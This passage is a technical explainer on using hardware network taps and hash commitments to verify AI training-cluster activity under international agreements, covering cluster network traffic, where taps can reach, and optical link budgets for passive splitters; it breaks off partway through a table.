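# Hardware network taps for auditing traffic between machines in AI training clusters

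## What is a network tap, and why put one in an AI training cluster?

A network tap is a device that copies the data on a link without stopping it. Network operators use taps to trace faults and watch for intruders. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that automated stock-trading networks, including the German exchange's, already run taps that can timestamp traffic on very fast links. Researchers who study possible international agreements on AI have proposed putting taps on the links of an AI data centre, so that a regulator or a rival state could check what the machines had been doing without seeing the data itself.

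Suppose a state declares that one of its data centres spent the spring answering customers' questions with a model already on the market. A rival suspects that half the accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that do the arithmetic of AI) were training a new, more capable model. Power meters alone might not settle the matter, because Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that an operator could make training look like ordinary service if it accepted a slowdown of perhaps 20%. The rival would learn far more by reading the code, but inspectors who can read everything can also copy whatever the customers typed and the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that its owner guards most closely. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes the aim as making AI governance credible without forcing states or firms to expose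 their secrets.

The *prover* runs the data centre and declares how it is used, and the *verifier* checks that declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) took both words from computer security. A prover may be a company, or a government that answers for the companies in its territory. A verifier may be a domestic regulator, an international inspectorate or another state. The two distrust each other because the verifier fears a false declaration and the prover fears theft.

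### The networks of a cluster

A training cluster is a large number of accelerators, often tens of thousands, networked to train one model together. A server holds a few accelerators, a rack holds several servers, and operators install racks in groups called pods, or "scalable units" in NVIDIA's terms.

Within a server or rack, the *scale-up network* joins accelerators over very short links, often copper, at speeds that Baker and colleagues put in terabytes per second. The *scale-out network* joins servers, racks and pods at closer to 100 gigabytes per second, usually over optical fibre beyond the rack. Large training runs depend heavily on the scale-out network. Commonly, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to compute gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust each weight. The groups then have to pool their gradients over this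 network before the next step. A *storage network* connects the servers to the machines that hold training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *External links* carry customers' requests, the model's answers and the operator's commands between the building and the outside world.

Engineers call traffic on the external links north-south and traffic inside the data centre east-west. Cankaya warns that no standard layout exists and that some operators send storage and management traffic through the same switches. A verifier would therefore have to trace the paths in each building before choosing where to put taps.

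### Passive and active taps

A *passive tap* copies the signal on a link and cannot alter the traffic. On a fibre link, the essential part is an optical splitter, a glass component that sends a fixed share of the light down a second fibre. The rest continues to its destination, slightly dimmer. An *active tap* receives the traffic, may delay or rewrite it, and sends it on.

Each packet of network data begins with a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information. The sender can choose some of the header's values freely, so a prover could hide a message in those values or in the timing of the packets. To counter this, an active tap can overwrite those values and change the packets' timing. But it also adds delay, and the links between accelerators are sensitive to delay. Cankaya therefore favours active taps on external links, where traffic is lighter, and passive taps on the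 networks that carry computation.

### Digests as commitments

A tap that sent the verifier a full copy of the traffic would reveal the secrets that the arrangement is supposed to protect. It would also produce too much data to manage. At 100 gigabytes per second, the copy would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Most recent designs instead pass the copy through a hash function, a published procedure that turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. The output is called the *digest*, and the input is its *preimage*.

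SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a digest of 64 hexadecimal digits whether the preimage is a single word or a terabyte of gradients. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but capitalizing the first letter gives a digest that begins 185f8db3. A sound hash function makes it infeasible to recover a preimage from its digest, or to find a different preimage with the same digest.

Those two properties turn a digest into a *commitment*. Suppose that in March a tap hashes a block of traffic and sends the verifier the digest, which on its own reveals almost nothing. In June the verifier selects that digest and demands the preimage. The prover, who has kept the data or can regenerate it, submits it to a secure facility that releases only an answer in an agreed form. The facility hashes the submission. If even one bit differs from what crossed the link in March, the digests will not match,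 so the prover cannot pass off altered data as the original.

A verifier can sometimes guess a short, predictable message from its hash. If theverifier suspects that the message was either "yes" or "no", they can hash both words and compare, so cryptographers often mix a secret random value into a message before committing to it. Hashes also match only if the data is identical, which can hurt an honest prover. Cankaya points out that data centres rarely keep packet headers for long, so if a tap hashed the raw stream, headers included, nobody could reproduce the digests later. A match shows only that the prover has handed over the bytes that crossed the link. To check whether the declared computation produced those bytes, the verifier would have to rerun parts of it.

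### From bandwidth limits to taps

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces one root of the network approach to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for a "fixed set", a small group of chips wired tightly to one another and hard to connect to any others. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed putting that restriction in the networking equipment around the chips instead of building it into the chips. In their example, a pod of 128 accelerators has ordinary internal links running at 400 gigabits per second or more, while special equipment limits traffic with other pods to about one megabit per second. That is enough for a chatbot's input and output text but far too little for pooling the gradients of a large model. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the setting without access to code, data or weights. However, the equipment does not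 record the content of the traffic, so it supports a claim that these accelerators took no part in a larger training run but provides little evidence of what they did instead.

Recording became prominent in July 2025, when *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, described a "digital perimeter", a boundary that data cannot cross without the verifier noticing. In one version, network hardware at the boundary keeps a full log for the prover and sends the verifier a stream of commitments. Perimeters can nest, with one around each pod and another around the building, so a smuggled message would have to get past two sets of equipment. Harack and colleagues thought it impractical to record the traffic between every pair of devices, and recommended concentrating on what enters and leaves a pod or the whole data centre.

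Later the same month, Baker and colleagues included taps as one of six layers in a wider verification scheme. The other five are security features in the chips, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The scheme divides the verifier's task into four subgoals, and taps serve two of them directly.

| Subgoal | What the verifier checks | What taps contribute |
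|---|---|---|
| 1A | The prover has described its declared uses accurately | Recorded traffic that should agree with the declared job |
| 1B | The declared models, data and code comply with the rules | Authentic data only; the tests themselves need separate trusted chips |
| 2A | Declared clusters have had no large undeclared uses | Traffic from an omitted job, which no declaration explains |
| 2B | No large undeclared clusters exist | Nothing; this takes inspections and the tracking of chips |

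"Large" here means the work of thousands of high-end accelerators over several months. Baker and colleagues imagined taps that log random samples of the traffic itself, for analysis on chips that both sides have secured. They said one step of that analysis was still unsolved, which is confirming from the samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

The designs of 2026 mostly give the verifier hashes and leave the content with the prover. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, build on all three earlier reports and specify a gateway for the external links that hashes everything entering or leaving. They say the gateway does not directly prevent a secret job from running, but is meant to keep the results from leaving unrecorded. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a related design, the "Glass Perimeter",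 in which an optical splitter sends a copy of each outgoing file to a hashing computer that the verifier owns.

Cankaya's feasibility study also considers taps further in, on the storage and scale-out networks. Cankaya argues that these would be redundant if the record at the external links were perfect, because it would contain every instruction that reached the accelerators from outside and every result that came back. But some information might pass unrecorded in headers or timing, and a tap on the links that carry gradients would record the traffic of a secret training run itself, as long as the run needed those links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite physical tap prototypes from Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026.

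### Why monitor from outside the chip?

The alternative approach builds verification into the accelerator, which gives the most direct evidence of what code and data it processed. Commercial chips already include some of the relevant security features. But Baker and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken comparable features, that a rival state may distrust the chip's maker, and that replacing four million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

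A tap sits on the cable, so an operator can add it to an existing cluster without modifying the accelerators or paying to replace them, even if the verifier does not trust them. The tap's job is also narrow enough that its makers can use older, simpler manufacturing processes, which leaves a rival with less to inspect. It is still hard to settle who would have to trust the finished device.

Harack and colleagues estimate that off-chip equipment might take as little as several months of focused effort, whereas redesigned chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's stock. The shorter estimate is optimistic, and they acknowledge many open questions about the difficulty, cost and time of committing to network traffic at scale. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because tapping all communication between accelerators would mean modifying proprietary, cutting-edge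 hardware right beside the chip. Taps placed further from the chip are easier to retrofit but record less. If a link is encrypted, a tap copies only ciphertext, and auditing the content would require the prover's keys.

### A prover who fears detection

No tap can restrain a prover who is willing to cheat openly by cutting the fibre and expelling the inspectors. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya designs against a prover who will cheat only if the cheating is likely enough to stay hidden, which the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call a covert adversary. In the worst case, the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies, with some of the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world. The verifier is equally capable and wants to steal the prover's model weights.

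Let *p* be the probability of detection, *C* the prover's loss if caught, and *G* its expected gain from cheating. The prover is deterred when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. Random sampling raises *p* while checking few records, because the verifier needs to find only one violation. If a secret job leaves 300 records and the verifier examines each with a probability of 1%, the chance of missing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that examining an illicit record always reveals the violation.

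Other terms are harder to control. *G* will be very high for a government that expects a decisive advantage from a secret model, and *C* depends on what other states would do about a violation. The prover can also rehearse an attack in private on a replica of the monitoring equipment, and use it only once it works reliably. Detection may also be ambiguous, because a digest that fails to match could mean cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a mistake in the audit software. Exposure has little consequence if the prover can always plead a malfunction, but treating every fault as a breach would wreck the agreement through false alarms. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its typical faults, and agreeing in advance on stages of deeper disclosure that end in a finding of either technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves the design of those stages to people with experience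 of verifying other weapons agreements.

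## Which training traffic crosses which links, and which of them can a tap reach?

A language model is a stack of layers. During training, text enters the first layer as tokens, fragments of about four characters each. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The training software measures how far the model's prediction was from the real text, then works back through the layers to compute the gradients. A large model needs more memory and arithmetic than one accelerator can supply, so engineers divide the work among thousands. How they divide it determines what the accelerators must send one another, how often, and over which links, and therefore what a tap in a given place can record.

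### Four ways to divide the work

*The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on AI training traffic, explains common training methods using a small model resembling OpenAI's GPT-2, with 128 million weights and 12 layers. The GPUs process text in batches of 32 sequences.

*Data parallelism* is a common arrangement in which copies of the model pool their gradients. In the example, each GPU holds one copy, and the GPUs pool their gradients with an *all-reduce*, which sums the gradients and gives every GPU the total. Each weight has one gradient, so at two bytes per gradient the example's gradients total 256 MB. The GPUs perform the all-reduce once per update, regardless of how much text they have processed since the last one.

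*Pipeline parallelism* gives each GPU a few consecutive layers. A GPU sends its activations to the neighbour that holds the next layers, and later gets gradients back. In the example, 50 MB crosses each boundary in each direction for every batch.

*Tensor parallelism* splits the arithmetic inside every layer. Each GPU then holds a partial result, and the group must combine these before the next operation can start. That takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each over 50 MB. With eight GPUs, the tutorial puts the interval between them at 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass. Slow exchanges delay the GPUs, so operators normally keep a tensor-parallel group within one server or rack. *TACO* (2026), a paper on compressing this traffic, identifies it as the main load on the links inside a server.

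*Expert parallelism* applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative sub-networks, or experts, and a small router picks one or a few for each token. Different GPUs hold different experts, so each token's activations have to travel to the right GPU and back. If eight GPUs share the experts and each token uses one, each GPU sends about 175 MB per layer per batch. The volume grows with the number of experts per token. According to *HybridEP* (2025), the traffic is so heavy and frequent that operators have almost entirely confined the method to high-performance local networks.

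Large runs combine several of these methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model with 405 billion weights on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Each server's eight GPUs formed a tensor-parallel group. Sixteen such groups made a pipeline that held one copy of the model, and 128 copies ran in data parallel. Meta chose this arrangement to suit the network. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, while data parallelism tolerates delay because the software can fetch weights and combine gradients in the background.

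Judging from the published settings, roughly nine-tenths of the bytes sent in the main stage of training never left a server. In that stage, each copy of the model processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, and each server handled about eight of the 126 layers. With the tutorial's formulas and 16-bit activations, each GPU sent about 237 GB per step to the others in its server for tensor parallelism. Between servers, it sent about 19 GB for data parallelism and 1 to 9 GB for pipeline parallelism in its simplest form.

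A tap outside the servers would have missed all of that traffic. But the remaining tenth included the gradients, and without exchanging them the 128 copies of the model would have diverged. The gradient exchange therefore matters more to a verifier looking for a large secret run than its share of the bytes suggests.

### How much data an all-reduce sends

The usual method for large gradients is a ring. Suppose *N* participants each hold *M* bytes of gradients, which the software cuts into *N* equal chunks. In each round, every participant passes one chunk to the next in the ring, which adds its own numbers to it. After *N* − 1 rounds, each participant holds one chunk that contains the complete sum. The finished chunks then travel round the ring for another *N* − 1 rounds, until everyone has all of them. Each round sends *M*/*N* bytes, so every participant sends

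2 × (*N* − 1) × *M*/*N* = 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *M*.

With two participants, each sends *M* bytes. With more participants, the amount each sends rises towards 2*M* but never reaches it, so the load on one participant's links depends mainly on the size of the model.

To apply this to a cluster, take a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 400 billion weights. Its 16-bit gradients occupy 800 GB. The operator runs one copy in each of 16 pods, and each pod has 256 accelerators. The accelerators in a pod first combine their gradients among themselves, so that each is left with a 256th of the pod's total, or about 3.1 GB. Each then joins a ring with its counterparts in the other 15 pods. Altogether a pod sends

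2 × 15/16 × 800 GB = 1,500 GB

per step and receives the same amount. If each accelerator has its own 400 Gbps link out of the pod, the 256 links carry 12.8 terabytes per second in each direction, and the exchange takes about 0.12 seconds.

The links would be quiet for most of the step. If a step covers 16 million tokens and each accelerator sustains 400 trillion operations per second, which both match Meta's figures, the computation takes roughly 25 seconds at the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. *AMD Instinct™ Network Traffic, Congestion Trends, and Harmonics in Scale-Out Networks* (Varble and Soundar, 2026) describes the same pattern in real clusters, where the GPUs all send at the full speed of their links and then leave the network nearly idle while they compute. A tap built for the average load would drop most of each burst.

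*The Life of a Token* describes a small experiment that trained the GPT-2-like model on up to seven machines joined by 10 Gbps links and recorded the packets with tcpdump, a standard capture program. The gradient exchanges appeared as bursts clear enough to time. By the ring formula, going from two machines to seven should multiply each machine's traffic by 1.7. The measured exchange time doubled, from 170 to 340 milliseconds, which is plausible given software overhead and the wait for slower machines. However, nobody tried to disguise the traffic.

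The formula also leaves open some settings that an honest prover can choose. Meta summed its gradients in 32-bit numbers, which doubles the size of that part of the exchange. Many operators also divide the weights themselves among the data-parallel copies and gather them when needed, which raises the volume to about 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism. The software library that carries out the all-reduce may use a tree instead of a ring, which moves the same total but loads the links unevenly. To compare recorded volumes with a declared job, a verifier would need the declaration to include all these settings.

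### What each tap position covers

Inside a pod, servers connect to *leaf switches*, and *spine switches* connect the leaf switches to one another. Traffic goes no higher than it needs to, so two servers on the same leaf switch can communicate without using a spine switch. A tap therefore records whatever passes through its level of the network, including traffic on its way to higher levels, but misses traffic that stays below it.

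| Tap position | Traffic the tap can record | Traffic it misses |
|---|---|---|
| External links | Prompts, answers, commands, files entering or leaving | Everything the machines send one another inside the building |
| Storage network | Training data, weights loaded, checkpoints saved | Gradients and activations |
| Between pods | Gradients of a run that spans several pods | Any run that fits in one pod |
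| Spine to leaf | The above, plus gradients and activations passing between leaf switches | Exchanges within a rack or under one leaf switch |
| Inside the rack | Tensor-parallel and expert-parallel exchanges | Work within a single accelerator |

**External links** carry by far the least data. Cankaya estimates the load for a Supermicro pod of 32 servers and 256 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs that only answers prompts, using throughput figures that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published for its own servers. If six servers process prompts and 26 generate answers at 14,800 tokens per second each, the pod produces about 385,000 tokens per second. A chatbot service typically sends each token with formatting that brings it to about 250 bytes, so the pod sends 96 MB per second, or 0.77 Gbps.

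Cankaya calls this figure a minimum. It leaves out file transfers and administrators' sessions, and a pod that generated images would send more. Even so, scaling the figure to a site with 200,000 GPUs gives only about 600 Gbps, which one or two modern optical links could carry.

**Storage network.** The same pod has 128 storage ports of 200 Gbps, or 25.6 Tbps in all, but seldom uses them all at once. Cankaya assumes that average use is around 6% of capacity, based on DeepSeek's documentation of its file system, which shows peaks of about 40 GB per second and an average of about 3 GB per second.

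Training text accounts for little of the traffic. At four bytes per token, a step of 16 million tokens needs only 64 MB of text, while each pod in the worked example sends 1,500 GB of gradients. Checkpoints are much larger than the text and come in bursts. Each GPU in Meta's cluster saved between 1 MB and 4 GB at a time, and the bursts briefly saturated a storage system built to sustain 2 TB per second. A tap on the storage links would record the loading of an undeclared model, but not the secret extra use of a declared model already in the accelerators' memory.

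**Between pods.** Cankaya puts the capacity of that 256-GPU pod's scale-out ports at 204.8 Tbps, assuming eight spine switches for traffic to other pods, each with 64 ports of 400 Gbps. The figure counts both directions, so it corresponds to 256 links carrying 400 Gbps each way, as in the worked example.

That is about 266,000 times the 0.77 Gbps of inference traffic expected on the external link, but it measures the capacity of the ports rather than their expected load. For a fairer comparison, the worked example has 1,500 GB leaving the pod every 25 seconds, an average of 480 Gbps, which is still more than 600 times the inference traffic. Because the volume is so large, Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link between pods but recording only random samples.

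How much a tap between pods can reveal depends on pod size. In the Supermicro system, any run on more than 256 GPUs has to send traffic between pods. Meta's pods held 3,072 GPUs each, so its run on 16,384 GPUs needed at least six pods, but a run a fifth as large could have fit in one or two. The links between Meta's pods had a seventh of the capacity of the network inside them, so its engineers designed the software to send as little as possible between pods. Because this is an ordinary commercial reason to limit that traffic, a prover who did the same would not arouse suspicion by doing so.

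**Spine to leaf.** Taps at this level would catch training runs that fit in one pod but span several racks. Cankaya expects it to be the lowest practical level to tap in most data centres, because the levels below have more links and their optics often have less light to spare. In Meta's cluster, each rack held two eight-GPU servers under a single switch, so these taps would have missed traffic between those two servers. The communication library, which the prover installs and configures, also affects which traffic reaches the taps, because it can route an exchange within a server or across the network.

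Baker and colleagues thought the connections between individual chips inside a rack were very hard to tap. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, exposes little about its signals, whereas standard tools can capture and read the Ethernet traffic between servers. Most of the wiring inside the rack is also copper, which a passive splitter cannot tap.

### Racks and pods that can hold a whole training run

In Meta's 2024 cluster, the part of the network that was hardest to tap connected GPUs in groups of eight. In NVIDIA's NVL72 design, it connects 72 GPUs in a single rack, all by copper. In the GB200 version, the copper links can carry a total of 130 TB per second, or about 1,040 Tbps, which is five times the capacity of all the scale-out ports in Cankaya's 256-GPU pod.

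These racks are spreading quickly. NVIDIA announced on 17 November 2026 that it had shipped the newest model, Vera Rubin NVL72. The model brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

A Vera Rubin rack has about 21 TB of fast memory. Training typically needs four to ten times as much memory as the weights alone, or 3 to 8 TB for Meta's 405-billion-weight model. One rack could therefore hold a complete copy and run both tensor and pipeline parallelism over copper, and only the data-parallel traffic would have to leave the rack.

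The share of traffic that stays inside a rack depends on how much text the rack processes between updates. If an operator repeated Meta's run using 256 racks of 64 GPUs each, with the same number of tokens per step, about 86% of the bytes would stay inside the racks. If faster chips let the operator use only 64 racks, each rack would process four times as much text per step, and the share would rise to about 96%. That reduction is realistic, since NVIDIA advertises that Vera Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs as the preceding generation, Blackwell. In both cases, each rack would still send out about 2.4 TB per step, because the gradients and weights would be the same size.

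The operator can also deliberately change the split between hidden and visible traffic, so a verifier could not treat any fixed split as normal. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) analyses the choice between moving weights and moving activations. Gathering the weights from other GPUs is more efficient when each GPU has many tokens to process. When each has few, a larger tensor-parallel group is better, as long as the group stays within the NVLink network.

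Taps between racks can catch a training run's gradients if the run spans several racks, but a run confined to one rack sends no gradients out. Cankaya considers this arguably the worst case for the verifier, and warns that a single NVL576, a larger rack planned for NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra chips, could pretrain a model that counted as frontier in early 2026.

Memory would be no obstacle, since the planned rack has about 150 TB, but time is a tighter limit. Meta's run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which its 16,384 GPUs could complete in about 67 days at the reported speed. According to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026), the Rubin Ultra enclosure, known as Kyber, contains 144 chips. The 576 in the older name counts pieces of silicon, four to a chip. If each chip were 30 times as fast as an H100, one rack would need more than eight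 months to repeat Meta's run. A prover willing to wait could therefore hide a 2024-scale run in a single rack, but a larger run would take years or need more racks, which would expose its gradients.

That rack is also late. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cites analysts at SemiAnalysis, who blame problems with a circuit board and say NVIDIA has dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. If they are right, 72 GPUs will remain the practical size of NVIDIA's copper networks through 2027.

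Google's machines already leave a larger gap in what taps can reach. Google joins its own accelerators, called TPUs, into pods that can exceed 9,000 chips. Copper connects the chips in small groups, and optical fibres connect the groups, but each fibre carries light in both directions at once, which makes it unusually hard to tap. If each chip were only twice as fast as an H100, one pod would have more computing power than Meta used for its whole run. Cankaya concludes that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one such pod, without sending any traffic through a tap between pods. The verifier would then have to rely on the external and storage taps, or find a way to tap the pod's internal fibres.

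Those outer taps would still have traffic to record. The prover must bring in its training text from somewhere, and 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 TB. It could avoid the storage network for a while by keeping the data and checkpoints on disks inside the servers. But to use the model anywhere else, it would have to get the weights out of the building. The finished weights of a 405-billion-weight model occupy 810 GB at 16 bits each. Sending them over the external link would move more data than a 256-GPU pod sends to its customers in two hours.

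## How can the light on a live link be copied without disturbing training?

On an optical link, a laser flickers at one end of each fibre, and a photodiode at the other end turns the flicker back into an electrical signal. A passive tap places an optical splitter between them. A manufacturer can make a splitter by heating two fibres side by side until they fuse, then stretching the joint until light leaks from one core into the other. The shape of the joint determines what share of the light crosses over.

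The splitter needs no power, so a power cut at the tap does not interrupt the link. It adds only the delay of the extra glass, about five nanoseconds per metre. Light sent backwards up the monitor leg would travel towards the laser, not the receiver, so it is hard for anyone holding that leg to insert data. An operator could also configure a switch to copy packets to a spare "mirror" port, but NEOX Networks' *NEOXPacketRaven Multimode Fiber Network TAPs* (2026) warns that such ports can discard damaged packets. In an audit, the prover would also control the switch.

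One link may need several splitters. A 400G-DR4 link, a common type that reaches up to 500 metres, carries 400 Gbps in each direction as four lanes of 100 Gbps, each on its own fibre, so copying both directions takes eight splitters. The related FR4 type sends its four lanes down one fibre per direction as four colours of light, so it needs only two.

### Decibels and split ratios

Engineers measure lost light in decibels (dB), because the losses along a link then add up instead of multiplying. If a component passes a fraction *f* of the light, its loss is

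−10 × log₁₀(*f*) dB.

Losing half the light is a loss of 3 dB, and losing nine-tenths is a loss of 10 dB. Engineers measure the power itself in dBm, which compares it with one milliwatt, so 0 dBm is 1 mW and −10 dBm is 0.1 mW.

A 90/10 splitter leaves 90% of the light on the live fibre, a loss of 0.46 dB, and sends 10% down the monitor leg, a loss of 10 dB. Real splitters lose slightly more. Cankaya allows 0.2 dB of excess loss for a good fused splitter, plus 0.05 dB for each of the two splices that weld it into the fibre.

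| Split (live/monitor) | Live fibre, ideal | Live fibre, with 0.3 dB extra | Monitor leg, ideal | Monitor leg, with 0.3 dB extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.01 dB | 3.31 dB | 3.01 dB | 3.31 dB |
| 70/30 | 1.55 dB | 1.85 dB | 5.23 dB | 5.53 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.46 dB | 0.76 dB | 10.00 dB | 10.30 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.22 dB | 0.52 dB | 13.01 dB | 13.31 dB |

Most commercial taps are near the top of that table. CommScope says taps usually divert 10% to 50% of the light, and Siemon reports that 50/50 is the most common ratio on links faster than 10 Gbps. A verifier who wanted to disturb training as little as possible would choose a 90/10 or 95/5 split, which diverts as little light as the low end of what most customers buy, or less.

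### A link budget for 400G-DR4

Cisco (2026) lists a minimum launch power of −2.9 dBm per lane (about 0.5 mW) for its 400G-DR4 module and a minimum received power of −5.9 dBm (about 0.25 mW). Any compliant transmitter should therefore reach any compliant receiver if the fibre, connectors and any tap lose a total of no more than 3 dB, the difference between the two figures.

Cankaya assumes 0.4 dB per kilometre for single-mode fibre, the kind that DR4 uses, and 0.35 dB for each connector. At the full 500 metres the fibre loses 0.2 dB. A direct cable has two connectors, one at each end, so it loses 0.9 dB in all. NVIDIA's reference design routes the cable through two patch panels, which makes four connectors and 1.6 dB. These margins remain:

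| Splitter | Two connectors | Four connectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 dB | 1.40 dB |
| 95/5 | 1.58 dB | 0.88 dB |
| 90/10 | 1.34 dB | 0.64 dB |
| 70/30 | 0.25 dB | −0.45 dB |
| 50/50 | −1.21 dB | −1.91 dB |

A 50/50 splitter exceeds the 3 dB limit on its own. With a 90/10 splitter, the link stays within the limit with up to five connectors.

Cankaya counts a link as feasible if at least 1.5 dB is left and as marginal between 0.5 and 1.5 dB, and concludes that 90/10 and 95/5 taps are feasible with either cabling. The component figures do not quite support this for the link with four connectors, which has less than 1.5 dB to spare even without a tap, so both ratios are marginal there. A 90/10 tap leaves 0.64 dB, which is easy to use up. Fitting the splitter with two more connectors instead of splices would reduce it to 0.04 dB. Even with splices, connectors that reflect too much light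 would reduce it to 0.34 dB, because they cut the allowance from 3 dB to 2.7 dB.

Laboratory results look much better. Corning's *Optical power strength loss?* (February 2024) describes tests in which engineers connected 400G modules from several vendors through a 50/50 tap, over fibre half as long as each type's rated reach, and dimmed the light until the link failed. All 13 results were passes, and the smallest margin was 4.3 dB. One DR4 receiver ran without bit errors at −11.0 dBm, less than a third of the light the specification requires.

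The 3 dB allowance has to cover the dimmest permitted laser paired with the least sensitive permitted receiver, whereas Corning, which sells the taps, tested ordinary modules that exceeded the minimum requirements. Corning also notes that patch panels would cause further light loss and that margins vary by module maker. A 50/50 tap would therefore probably work on many DR4 links when first installed, but the specification doesn't guarantee it. A prover who has to keep thousands of links running for years will care most about the weakest ones.

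### Uneven margins in a working cluster

*Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters* (John, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tracks the health of its optical modules. Cankaya uses the paper's measurements of the lowest power that modules of one representative type received over a day. The value marked P1 was −3.42 dBm, and a wide tail extended below −8 dBm. If P1 means the first percentile, 99% of the modules stayed above −3.42 dBm, while a few received a third as much light or less.

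A tap takes 0.5 or 0.8 dB from every link. Most links would not be affected, but some in the tail of the distribution would start to fail. Lasers also dim with age, and Cisco's *The Critical Role of High-Quality Optics in AI Networks* adds that temperature swings in AI racks can reduce a link's margin and cause errors. Cankaya expects a 90/10 tap to raise the failure rate measurably across a fleet, and therefore prefers 95/5 where the monitor leg can work with less light. This is a prediction from the shape of the distribution for Meta's modules, which had no taps.

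Even a few extra failures matter because a training run can go only as fast as its slowest link. When one accelerator cannot deliver its gradients, the all-reduce stalls for all of them, and a long enough stall forces the run to restart from its last checkpoint. Operators have traditionally measured the mean time between failures or the share of modules they replace each year. Meta proposes an Annual Interruption Rate instead, because a link that briefly drops and recovers can disrupt a job even if no module is replaced.

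The 16 pods in the earlier worked example each have 256 links to the others, 4,096 in all. If each link were interrupted once in ten years, the cluster would have about 410 interruptions a year, or more than one a day. If taps raised that rate by a tenth, there would be 41 more a year. These rates are invented, but a pilot could measure the real ones by tapping half of a cluster's links and comparing the two halves over some months. The operator's monitoring would show which links are already dim, so technicians could clean their connectors or replace the modules before fitting a splitter.

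### Multimode fibre

DR4's single-mode fibre has a core about 9 micrometres wide, so narrow that light can take only one path through it. Multimode fibre has a core about 50 micrometres wide, so light takes many paths of slightly different length, and the pulses blur into one another over distance. Multimode links work with cheaper lasers, at a wavelength of 850 nanometres instead of 1,310, so operators often choose them for short runs inside a pod.

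Multimode links leave very little room for a tap. Cankaya finds passive taps feasible on them only with a 95/5 split and direct cabling, and not at all with the usual patch panels. Newer modules may leave even less room. Cisco allows its 800G multimode module only 1.7 dB of loss over 50 metres. The fibre takes 0.15 dB of that and two connectors take 0.7 dB, so a 95/5 splitter would leave 0.33 dB. With four connectors, only 0.15 dB is left before adding the tap.

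A second difficulty is that the copy is too faint for a standard receiver. A splitter that leaves enough light for the live link sends only 5% to the monitor leg, a drop of 13 dB. A standard multimode receiver needs about −4.6 dBm, and Cankaya expects a purpose-built one to need perhaps 2 dB less. Even then, the laser would have to launch more than 6 dBm, but Cisco's module averages 4 dBm at most. The copy can't be amplified either, because Cankaya knows of no optical amplifier at 850 nanometres that suits these fast signals.

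NEOX sells passive multimode taps for links of up to 400 Gbps, so some multimode links can clearly tolerate them. But in an AI cluster with patch panels, the verifier would more likely ask the prover to change one level of the network to single-mode fibre. The cost would depend on whether the cluster is already built. The problem should also become less common, because multimode fibre is reaching its limits of speed and distance and the industry is moving towards single-mode throughout.

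### Enough light for the copy

Diverting less light is always better for the live fibre, but it leaves a weaker signal on the monitor leg. Cankaya takes the typical launch power of a 400G-DR4 lane as 0 to 3 dBm, so a 90/10 splitter near the transmitter delivers roughly −10 to −7 dBm to the tap, and a 95/5 splitter delivers roughly −13 to −10 dBm.

Those powers, and the receiver figures below, refer to the difference between the signal's brightest and dimmest levels, which IEEE 802.3's *IEEE Draft P802.3bs/D3.1* (2017) defines as the outer optical modulation amplitude. The laser uses four brightness levels, a scheme called PAM4, so each symbol carries two bits. Each lane sends 53.125 billion symbols per second, or 53.125 gigabaud (GBaud), according to FS's data sheet *QSFP-DD 400GBASE-DR4 1310NM 500M TRANSCEIVER*. That makes 106.25 Gbps, of which 100 Gbps is data and the rest is coding overhead.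 The total for four lanes is 400 Gbps, although Cankaya labels this class of signal "400G per lane". Similarly, 112 GBaud corresponds to about 200 Gbps per lane, not 800.

Laboratory receivers can read dimmer signals than standard transceivers, and a tap could use one. Cankaya cites one by Chen and colleagues (2024) that needed only −9.7 dBm at 56 GBaud, using an ordinary photodiode followed by circuits that sharpen the blurred signal. Without such circuits, another group's receiver needed about −6 dBm. At 112 GBaud, the best result Cankaya found was −4.8 dBm, by Declercq and colleagues (2025). The receiver needs three times as much light at this rate because each symbol lasts half as long and the electronics admit more noise. A receiver with an avalanche photodiode, which multiplies the current inside the detector, can read still dimmer signals. Commercial long-reach 400G modules that use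 one work at −12.1 dBm.

Subtracting the splitter's losses and the receiver's requirement from a launch power of 0 to 3 dBm gives these margins on the monitor leg:

| Receiver | 50/50 | 90/10 | 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photodiode, 56 GBaud | 6.4 to 9.4 dB | −0.6 to 2.4 dB | −3.6 to −0.6 dB |
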